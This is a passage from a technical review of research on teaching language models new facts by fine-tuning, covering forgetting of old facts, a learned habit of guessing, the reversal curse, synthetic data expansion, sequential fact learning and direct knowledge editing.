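The table only partly supports Pletenev and colleagues' conclusion that mixing known and new facts is the best strategy. Adding one known fact per new one usually helped, by a few points for most dataset sizes, but adding ten made things worse in three of the five rows. The best-looking figure, 14.9%, comes from a model that learned only 48% of its 3,000 new facts, so it may have forgotten less because it learned less. Kaplan and colleagues also trained their model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and it still lost 15 points. The timing of the known facts might matter more than their number, since Dang and colleagues needed only a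 small batch at the end of training.

Adding rewordings of the new questions sped up learning and did less harm on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But adding ten rewordings per fact generally moved more old facts into a lower category than adding one. Scores on MMLU dropped noticeably when each new fact came with ten extra examples of either kind.

Training on ten new facts did more damage than training on a hundred. A model trained on ten facts answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, while the original model's most frequent answer came up 661 times. This looks like the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe. That shift should weaken as the new answers become more varied, which may explain why a hundred facts did less damage. Fine-tuning on a company's thirty pages about one product could well make a model overuse one answer in the same way.

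### Learning to guess

The original Llama model declined to answer 3,189 (15%) of Pletenev and colleagues' questions, for example by saying it couldn't find any information. After training on one new fact, it declined 758 times, and after training on ten, it never declined. Every training example rewards giving an answer, so always answering is easy to learn and doesn't require an adapter to store much.

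This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' evidence that forgetting is not just a habit of guessing, because their test covers only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. A model can still answer all of those questions and yet become more likely to make up facts about people it has no information about. Forgetting facts and making them up are probably two separate kinds of damage, and the customer in the product example would suffer from both.

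Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, give evidence about the second kind from ordinary instruction data. They broke the answers in 3,468 crowd-written conversations into separate claims and asked Qwen3 4B several questions about each claim that depends on factual knowledge. The model couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of these claims. They then had another model rewrite the answers without the unknown claims, and compared models fine-tuned on the two versions by asking them for biographies of 500 people.

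Among the biographies the models did write, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. However, the model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Refusing the hardest cases raises the share of correct claims on its own. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, which suggests that the caution was mostly well placed. The tradeoff is reasonable for an encyclopedia-style assistant, but the method works by removing new facts from the data, so it doesn't help a company that wants to add them.

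### The first few hundred steps

Kaplan and colleagues found that old facts disappear as the model learns new ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that the loss came before the learning, though in a smaller and more artificial setting. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. It began to learn about them only with longer training. Adding more new people made the collapse worse.

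The initial training, which had three phases, gives a clue to the reason. The model first quickly learned which birthplaces and employers are common. Its loss then stayed flat for a long period, roughly proportional in length to the number of people. Finally, it learned who was born where. During the flat period, the attention layers were learning to pass the person's name to where the model uses it. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the flat period disappeared.

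As soon as the model had learned about particular people, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning on new people must first undo this misplaced confidence. Because the model is confidently wrong about each new fact, each one produces a nearly full-strength gradient update, which changes weights that old facts depend on.

Zucchet and colleagues also checked which part of the network caused the forgetting. Attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with a single hidden layer and no attention showed the same collapse. This agrees with the freezing experiment in a pretrained model, where training the MLP layers was enough to produce all of the forgetting.

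Replaying old biographies alongside the new ones helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The timing may differ from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment because their 8,000 known facts act as a form of replay from the start and their model had much broader pretraining. Stopping early when fine-tuning on a small dataset could leave a model that has lost old facts without learning the new ones, so it isn't always the cautious choice.

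### Facts the model half knew

A model learns a real fact much faster if it already has some trace of it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) studied this using the codes of a medical vocabulary, in which ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. The codes are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model with LoRA on 800 terms, using five wordings of the question for each.

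Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9% over 20 passes. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms it already had latent knowledge of and 69.7% of the others. Learning a term took an average of 2.9 passes in the first group and 11.4 in the second. Terms in the first group that the model had got right in at least 10% of samples took about one pass.

Terms with latent knowledge may be more common in medical writing, so the researchers used a statistical model that adjusts for how often each term and code appear in published papers and how many diseases the vocabulary links to the term. Latent knowledge still multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.6, averaged over the whole training run. The effect varied during training, and the model had finished learning the terms with latent knowledge by the tenth pass.

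When the facts in a small dataset are real, some of the gain from fine-tuning is better access to what pretraining had already stored, which makes it harder to say how many facts the model newly learned. That can't explain most of the gain here, since the figures imply that the model had detectable latent knowledge of fewer than one term in ten, and it learned most of the rest too. Kaplan and colleagues' invented places are stronger evidence of new learning, because pretraining could not have stored which country Bergadena is in.

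Training the model on some codes did little to teach it others. In a second vocabulary, the researchers trained it on 400 terms and tested 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Only 5.8% of these became correct at any point in 20 training passes, and they were mostly terms for which the model had latent knowledge. Previously correct terms were more likely to go wrong if they weren't in the training data, but there were only 43 such terms, so the comparison is rough.

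### Tests through commercial services

Most companies that fine-tuned a leading model did so through its developer's website, with few settings. OpenAI says its service produces a model that more reliably generates "your desired style and content". Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the claim about content in *FineTuneBench*, using three OpenAI models and two Google models. They trained the models on question-and-answer pairs for up to 30 passes, then asked either the same questions or altered ones. The table gives the best accuracy each OpenAI model reached after any number of passes, so all the figures are slightly high.

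| Facts and test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, same question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent news, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people, same question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Renamed code functions, same question | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Renamed code functions, used in code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Changed medical guidelines, same question | 96% | 60% | 72% |
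| Changed medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |

The fine-tuned models could nearly always repeat a new fact when asked the training question again. They differed widely when the question was reworded, and applying a changed fact was harder still. They did little or no better than the original model on questions that needed a small inference, such as whether an invented person who weighs 189 pounds weighs more than 150.

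The models also repeated some learned answers when details of the question had changed. After learning the temperature at a baseball game on a date in 2024, they gave the same temperature for a date years in the future. At most 10% of answers to such altered questions were acceptable refusals, another sign of the shift towards guessing.

GPT-4o mini did best, but this is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models learn facts better. The services don't disclose how they train, and the researchers left the learning rate at its default, which might have suited one model better than another. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash memorised at most 6% of the new facts, and for the invented people they mostly went on replying that no such person existed. The likeliest explanation is that Google's default settings changed the models too little, since open models of a similar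 or much smaller size learn thousands of facts with an ordinary LoRA adapter.

These results are from late 2024, and developers have since replaced all five models. Companies also have fewer chances to repeat the test. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

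## Tests of retrieval: facts that are learned but cannot be recalled in other words

Several models in *FineTuneBench* answered nearly every question they had trained on but failed when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions. Such a model may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may have learned it well but tied it to the original wording. More training should help in the first case but may do nothing in the second.

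### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported an early and extreme case in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description that fits nobody else, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". In training, the name always came before the description for 30 of the facts and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that the order doesn't matter.

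The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 and asked it questions it had not trained on. When the training text put descriptions before names, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of the names. When the text put names first, the model gave the right description for 50.0% of the names but never the right name for a description. The 50.0% is low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

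Even log-probability, a much more sensitive test, showed no sign of learning. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same dataset. Changing the training settings didn't help, and neither did writing the facts as questions and answers or using a dataset more than ten times larger. But models easily reversed a fact when the original sentence was in the prompt.

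The associative-memory account of interference suggests why a fact learned in one direction may not be recalled in the other. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" adds a term that leads from the key for Barrington to an answer about the film. Getting from the film to Barrington requires a separate term with the film as the key, which the training does not create.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals, though Llama models without such training had the same problem.

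One remedy is to train the model on the missing direction too. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. But a model that passes such a test may have learned two facts instead of one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods that reduce the curse. The methods worked only if the model had to predict the missing name during training, and its internal representations looked as though it had stored each direction separately.

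This is a practical problem for the company with thirty pages about one product. If the manual always names the product before its temperature limit, the model may be able to answer "What is its lowest safe temperature?" but not "Which of your products works at −17 °C?"

### Invented biographies

In the same month, in a study that came before their work on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li reported a failure that didn't involve reversal. They pretrained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Because the models had never seen questions about the second half, they could answer correctly only by extracting facts from the biographies.

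With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Even a model with 682 million parameters failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Varying the text helped, as the table shows.

| Biographies in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
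| Same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to associate the employer with the preceding birth date, city and university rather than with the person. When the model had been trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the facts in shuffled order, the classifier identified almost every fact as soon as the model had read the person's name.

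This may explain why, with single biographies, the models answered 33% of questions about birth dates but did poorly on everything else. The birth date always came directly after the name, so it was the only fact the models could learn without relying on other facts about the person.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a related pattern in facts from ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned models to answer factual questions with arbitrary labels, such as an animal for each continent. Across eleven models and 70 kinds of fact, the models generalised better when a linear classifier could easily read the original fact from their representations before fine-tuning, and whether they could recall the fact mattered less. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "inert" if a model can recall it but can't build on it.

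Allen-Zhu and Li's models were pretrained only on biographies, so a failure this complete is unlikely in a model with ordinary pretraining. Two other results suggest that a model doesn't need varied text about every fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography each. Including several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had just one. In both cases, the models seem to have learned a way of storing or retrieving facts that also worked for facts about other people.

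### Learning to answer before learning the facts

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this directly by separating the two kinds of learning. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and invented countries with invented capitals. Training had two stages:

1. Both models learned 1,000 capitals. The "statement-only" model saw them only in sentences such as "The capital of A is B." The "five-form" model also saw them as a label with a value ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and a command to name the capital.
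2. Both models then learned 1,000 new capitals from exactly the same text, which contained only plain statements. They saw each new fact about eleven times.

Any difference in how well the models recall the new capitals must therefore come from the earlier stage. The table gives the share of 300 new capitals that each model produced correctly, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
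|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (training wording) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" (list form) | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The statement-only model had learned the facts about as strongly as the other model, since both gave the right answer almost the same log-probability in the training wording. Lowering the learning rate left its score on the list form at 0.0%. Training four times longer on the new facts did too, so more passes over the same sentences don't fix this kind of failure.

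The skill carried over to other facts surprisingly well. A model whose earlier training used currencies instead of capitals later recalled 90.0% of the new capitals in list form. Even when the earlier training paired every country with the wrong capital, the model recalled 63.9%. The model evidently learned from the five forms how to respond to a request, largely regardless of what the answers were.

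The benefit carried over much less well to other wordings. The list form is the label form from the earlier training with a dash in front, so it is hardly a new wording. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier forms, and the five-form model still failed on them most of the time. The experiment is strong evidence that practice with one set of facts helps with another, but it only weakly supports the idea that training on a few request forms prepares a model for whatever a customer might type.

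Seeing some facts in the five forms during the main training also helps. When Jang and colleagues skipped the earlier practice but wrote 5% of the new capitals in the five forms, the model recalled 38.1% of the others in list form. With 20%, it recalled 74.4%. When they instead wrote 5% as reworded statements, it recalled only 0.3%. A company could therefore add questions and answers about some of its facts and expect the model to recall more of the rest, provided the added text resembles what customers will ask.

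### The state just before the answer

At each token, every layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. Jang and colleagues use "context state" for the hidden state at the last token before the answer ("is" in one request, a colon in another). They suspected it was important because recall depended so much on the last few words of a request. Changing the list form to end in "is" raised the statement-only model's recall from 0.0% to 94.8%, while putting 30 tokens of unrelated text in front of a request had little effect.

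To test this, they ran the training wording, "The capital of X is", and saved the context state from an early layer. They then ran the list form with its context state replaced by the saved one, and recall rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut recall in the training wording from 99.7% to 2.3%. Swapping in a random state of the same size did not restore recall, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name. The capitals were stored in the weights, but the list form did not trigger their recall.

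A replacement state from a different fact also worked. One from a request about another country gave 95.1%, and one from a question about a currency gave 94.6%. Much of the effect comes from the final word. A state taken from the unrelated text "The weather today is" still gave 73.4% at the same layer, but only 1.8% two layers later. In the associative-memory account, the key seems to depend on the request's wording as well as its subject, so replacing "is" with a colon can produce a key that no longer matches.

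The researchers also trained the model on the same plain statements about the new capitals but, for most of them, shifted its context state towards the one that another form of request would have produced. They did not apply these shifts at test time. Recall with "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, although the shifts had not used that form. Random shifts of the same size gave 10.0%. This method requires access to a model's internals during training, so for now most companies would find it easier to write more varied text.

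Most of this detailed work uses the 410-million-parameter model, and the largest model in the study has only about 1.5 billion parameters. The failure of statement-only training also varied between models of similar size. Without training on other forms, Llama 3.2 1B recalled 4.8% of the capitals in list form and Qwen2.5 1.5B recalled 60.3%. Qwen's pretraining had presumably already taught it much of what the five forms teach. Models tuned as chat assistants have been trained on many more kinds of request, so they may need even less training on other forms. But GPT-4o also did badly on the reworded questions in *FineTuneBench*, so large commercial models can have this problem too.

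A model may also be able to recite two facts but not combine them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) traces this to where the model stores the facts. When the researchers copied information from the layers that held a fact to the layers that needed it, the model could reason with facts it had otherwise only memorised. With further training the facts spread to more layers, and in successful cases the model no longer needed the copying. Often the spread stopped early. Once a model predicts the training text almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero and the gradient is too small to change much else.

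### What the model has to do during training

The form of the training task also affects how much a model retains. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, collected 126 facts about events in 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the EU AI Act. They turned the facts into four kinds of exercise and trained models on one kind at a time. They tested the models with direct questions that shared only essential names with the training questions, and with broader questions that required applying a fact. Before training, most models could answer 5–10% of the questions.

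| Training task | Direct questions, reported average | Broader questions, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 48% | 24% |
| Fill in a blank | 32% | 15% |
| Convert the text to JSON, a structured data format | 20% | 16% |
| Translate from French to English | 17% | 12% |

Jan and colleagues attribute the gap to "depth of cognitive engagement", but a simpler explanation is that some training tasks include the fact in the prompt. In the translation task, the prompt contains the fact in French, so the model can predict every English word without storing anything. Its loss on those words is therefore low, and the gradient does little to store the fact. The same is true of converting text to JSON. A question leaves out the answer, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning it. Training on questions also has an advantage because the tests are questions, and Jang and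 colleagues' results show how much a familiar form of request can help.

A more direct test supports this explanation. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, trained models on questions and answers about invented news. When they placed the news item before each question in the training text, the models learned almost nothing, although the questions and answers were the same. They call this "contextual shadowing". The model can predict the answer from the news item in its context, so training does little to store the fact in its weights. The same could happen with a long manual that gives the temperature limit on page 2 and again on page 20. If both pages are in the same training sequence, the second mention may teach the model very little.

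### Turning a few pages into many

If a model needs to meet a fact in many forms, one solution is to have another model write them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, a total of 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. For many pairs and triples of these entities, GPT-4 writes a passage about how they are related, with the document in its prompt.

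EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for each token of the original documents. Training on them raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone lowered it to slightly below 39.5%. Paraphrasing helped much less than EntiGraph, and its benefits grew more slowly as the researchers added text.

The new knowledge seems to have come from the documents and not from GPT-4, which answered only 51.3% of the questions without the text in its prompt. But rewriting can't add facts that the documents don't contain, so Yang and colleagues offer a simple model of why it helps. Suppose each fact is a link between two entities and a language model knows only the links it has trained on. A manual may say in one place that a heater uses a certain sensor, and in another that the sensor shuts off at −17 °C.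 A generated passage about the heater and the temperature spells out the link between them. After t passages, the share of possible links that the model knows is roughly

accuracy(t) ≈ p + C [1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ],

where p is the share already stated in the documents and C is the further share that one can deduce from them. The deducible links fall into groups: μₖ is the size of group k as a fraction of the total, and aₖ is the chance that one passage supplies a given link in it. If that chance is 1%, the model has a 63% chance of having seen the link after 100 passages. Links that many passages supply come early and the rest take much longer, so each further gain needs more text. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, though it assumes that models never deduce links for themselves.

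Questions and answers are another way to expand a text. Park and colleagues wrote 75 invented news items, such as the definition of a new operation called "addiplication", (x + y) · y. They tested whether models could apply the news, for example by working out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models fine-tuned on the news alone did poorly. The researchers then had each model write 1,024 training conversations for every item, with that item in its prompt. Questions and answers worked best, and paraphrases were much less effective. After training on questions and answers, larger models did almost as well on mathematics and programming as they did with the news in the prompt, but a clear gap remained in the other subjects.

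Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model propose strategies for studying each document, such as paraphrasing, testing itself or drawing analogies, and then write new text using each strategy. They compared this with simpler methods on difficult trivia questions drawn from Wikipedia. For each method that involved writing new text, they generated about 4 billion words from about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, or several hundred thousand words per article.

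| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The researchers got the best result by telling the model to prepare for a trivia contest, but it still reached 63.3% without that hint. The new text generated with each method contained most of the answers, so missing facts don't explain the differences in scores. The text from Active Reading was more varied, which Lin and colleagues think is the main reason it worked better. The 8-billion-parameter model also did better with its own text than with text from a 70-billion-parameter model (66.3% against 62.3%), perhaps because its own wording was easier for it to predict.

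As with the medical codes, some of this gain may come from better recall of facts the model had already learned in pretraining, which almost certainly included the Wikipedia articles.

When Lin and colleagues trained on 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Asked who had won a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Overlap between the articles seems to have weakened recall of the new facts. The researchers recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. The target articles then made up only 2.5% of the data, but the number of training steps on them stayed the same. A small share of the data therefore needn't prevent learning if the total exposure is large enough, though the researchers couldn't say why the ordinary text helped.

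### Training compared with a document in the prompt

A company could avoid all this by putting the relevant pages in the prompt, usually with a search system that finds them for each question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The table compares the two approaches for models with 8 billion parameters. FinanceBench is a set of questions about companies' financial filings.

| Method and test | Before training | After training | Original model with documents in the prompt |
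|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Active Reading, Wikipedia trivia | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, FinanceBench | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |

EntiGraph therefore gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, and Active Reading matched the prompt on trivia. The prompt was still far ahead on FinanceBench, where many questions also require reasoning or calculation. According to *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), earlier ways of expanding documents levelled off at an accuracy 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms, while a new recipe with more varied text beat retrieval by 4.4%. If retrieval scored 60%, that lead would be less than 3 percentage points.

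The comparison favors training, because small models don't make full use of a document in the prompt. With the right article, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct correctly answered 90.6% of the trivia questions, compared with 65.9% for the smaller model. GPT-4 correctly answered 86.1% of the questions about articles and books when it had the text. A company that can use a strong model will probably get more correct answers by putting the manual in its prompt than by training a small model on it.

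Training can also be combined with retrieval. With retrieval, Yang and colleagues' trained model scored 62.6% and the original model scored 60.4%. At EntiGraph's ratio, the company's thirty pages would become about 3.5 million tokens, which is cheap to generate and train on. But Park and colleagues found that training on a news item sometimes made a model worse at using the same item in its prompt, although longer training often reversed the damage. The company would therefore need to test the trained model with and without the manual in the prompt.

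## Facts written one after another: erased or out of reach

A company that has trained a model on one product will probably want to add another a few months later. The model then has to learn new facts without losing the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by teaching a model invented facts one at a time, so that training on each fact started from weights that the earlier facts had already changed.

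### Twenty facts in a row

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and twenty facts like the one about Zorvathine, most of which contradict what the model learned in pretraining. For each fact, the researchers took three steps:

1. Train a new rank-16 LoRA adapter on examples of that fact alone.
2. Merge the adapter into the model's weights.
3. Test the merged model on new questions, without the fact in the prompt, then start on the next fact.

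The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, each of which reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, described one of its consequences, or contrasted it with the rule it breaks.

Besides recall and paraphrase questions, the test included three harder types. One application question was how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. Composition questions, such as the one about a vessel of liquid nitrogen, required combining the fact with other knowledge. One counterfactual question was how the metal's response to cooling differs from that of an ordinary metal.

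Right after training on a single fact, models that had seen only repeated statements of it could often state it, which is enough for lenient grading, but not apply it, which strict grading requires. Training on varied examples nearly closed this gap. Training eight times longer on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve performance on the three harder types of question. But training on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the model doesn't need to see a fact's consequences in training to reason with it.

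After teaching the model a twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested it on the first nineteen, using every type of question except counterfactuals. Under strict grading, it answered 1% correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. Varied examples helped a great deal, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong after only twenty facts.

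Self-distillation, which protected old facts well in question-and-answer fine-tuning, did worse here than ordinary training on varied examples. The teacher was a copy of the current model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without that prompt. Final accuracy was 13% when the teacher generated the training answers, and 27% or 31%, depending on the form of the loss, when the student generated them. The poor results may be partly because the teacher had already been damaged by training on all the earlier facts.

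A larger gap between strict and lenient accuracy after the first fact was also associated with lower accuracy after twenty facts. The rank correlation was −0.68 across fifteen combinations of data, training method and type of weight update.

### Why the later facts matter more

These results don't show whether varied examples make a fact more durable or make the facts taught after it less damaging to it. To separate the two effects, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one original fact and then ten later ones, choosing the training data for the original fact and the later facts independently. They used 24 original facts, with three training runs each. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the ten later ones.

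| Training data for the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average when they were for the later facts, but lowered it by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, when they were for the original fact. So how the company trains its model on the second product mostly determines whether the model can still answer questions about the first.

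An original fact learned from repeated statements surprisingly ended up as usable as one learned from varied examples, although the two had differed widely in usability right after training. The varied examples about later facts may have given Qwen3 practice in answering questions, and this practice may have helped it use the original fact too, much as practice with one set of invented capitals helped models recall another.

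Another possible explanation is the size of the updates. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on varied examples, and they did not control for this. An easy test would be to train on repeated statements with a lower learning rate. If size is the whole explanation, this should do as little damage as training on varied examples.

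Keeping the updates at right angles to each other barely helped. O'Neill and colleagues tried O-LoRA, a method that penalises overlap between the input directions of a new adapter and those of earlier ones. The overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty, 44.4% without it, and 45.6% with ordinary merged adapters.

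Even without O-LoRA's penalty, the adapters overlapped almost as little as random sets of directions would. Qwen3-4B's internal states have 2,560 dimensions, so two random sets of 16 directions overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006, on average. O-LoRA also doesn't directly reduce the overlap between the internal inputs for different facts, so two adapters at right angles to each other can still both respond to the input for an old fact.

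### What is left of a forgotten fact

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth write in 54 cases, counting each fact in each training run as one case. In these cases, the statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. If the original gain was 10, for example, the statement would still be about 1,000 times more probable than before any training, but only about a twentieth as probable as right after the model learned the fact.

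Of 327 incorrect answers about these facts, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact the model had learned later. Later facts seem to have displaced earlier ones in the model's answers. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe, which should be especially strong when a model trains on one fact at a time.

This suggests that the facts were out of reach rather than erased, but a rise in log-probability doesn't prove that anyone could retrieve them. Some of the remaining 69% may reflect the style of the statements, since the model later trained on many similar sentences. A comparison with invented statements that the model had never seen would show how much of it is due to style.

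The model may also have become worse at answering questions of any kind, but this is unlikely to account for all of the forgetting. After twenty facts taught with varied examples, its average score on 100 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the researchers put each of the twenty facts back in the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions correctly, so it could still reason with most facts it was given. These scores come from the runs with varied examples, though, and nearly all the completely forgotten facts come from the runs with repeated statements, where the general damage may have been different.

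A stronger test would be to bring back a forgotten fact without showing it to the model again. O'Neill and colleagues did not try this, but researchers who study direct weight editing have.

### Overwriting a fact by formula

Direct editing skips most of the training process. An editing method first finds a layer that matters for recalling a fact, then calculates a change to one of its MLP matrices. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified formula for ROME, an early method that changes one fact at a time:

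W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Here k is the key for the subject and v is an output that leads the model to give the new answer, which the method finds by gradient descent. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For another subject with key h, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (k · h) / (k · k),

so the damage to other facts again depends on how much the keys overlap.

MEMIT, a later method, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. It looks for the change that best fits the new facts while keeping the outputs for a sample of old keys close to what they were. *AlphaEdit* (2024) goes further and allows only changes that have no effect on the sampled keys. It multiplies each update by a matrix P for which Pk₀ = 0 for every sampled key k₀, so that

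(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀.

In theory, any number of edits would then leave the old facts alone.

### Undoing an edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that an edited fact can often be restored by a much simpler method than teaching it again, which suggests that the edit did not really replace it. They used ROME and MEMIT to change facts in three models, for example changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask, which sets selected entries of the edited matrix to zero, to restore the original answers to a large set of edited facts.

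The mask also worked on edits to facts outside its training set. It removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the matrix's entries, and the model again ranked the original answer above the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 60% to 78% of cases. The mask was never trained on these facts, so it can't have supplied them, and they must have survived somewhere in the model.

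Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit adds an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers pick up at the expense of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. Removing the signal seems to remove the edit. When the researchers applied the mask during ROME's edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

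Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old facts without changing the model's weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a set of 16 vectors that can be placed before any question, then tested the vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, the vectors restored the unedited model's top answer for 80% of the facts. A prefix of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a prompt, restored it for 49%.

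These results are strong evidence that direct editing usually hides a fact instead of erasing it. They apply less clearly to O'Neill and colleagues' forgotten facts. A fact about Marie Curie may have appeared many times in pretraining and been stored in many layers, while an edit changes only one or a few of them. Qwen3 learned about Zorvathine in a few dozen steps, and training on each later fact changed matrices throughout the model. In their ROME experiments, Holmov and colleagues also used models with only one edit each, so the result doesn't show what would survive a long series of edits.

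### Stored facts that models can't recall

Baser and colleagues' method also raised factual recall by a relative 54% in unedited models. Models evidently fail to recall some of what they store even when nothing has overwritten it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

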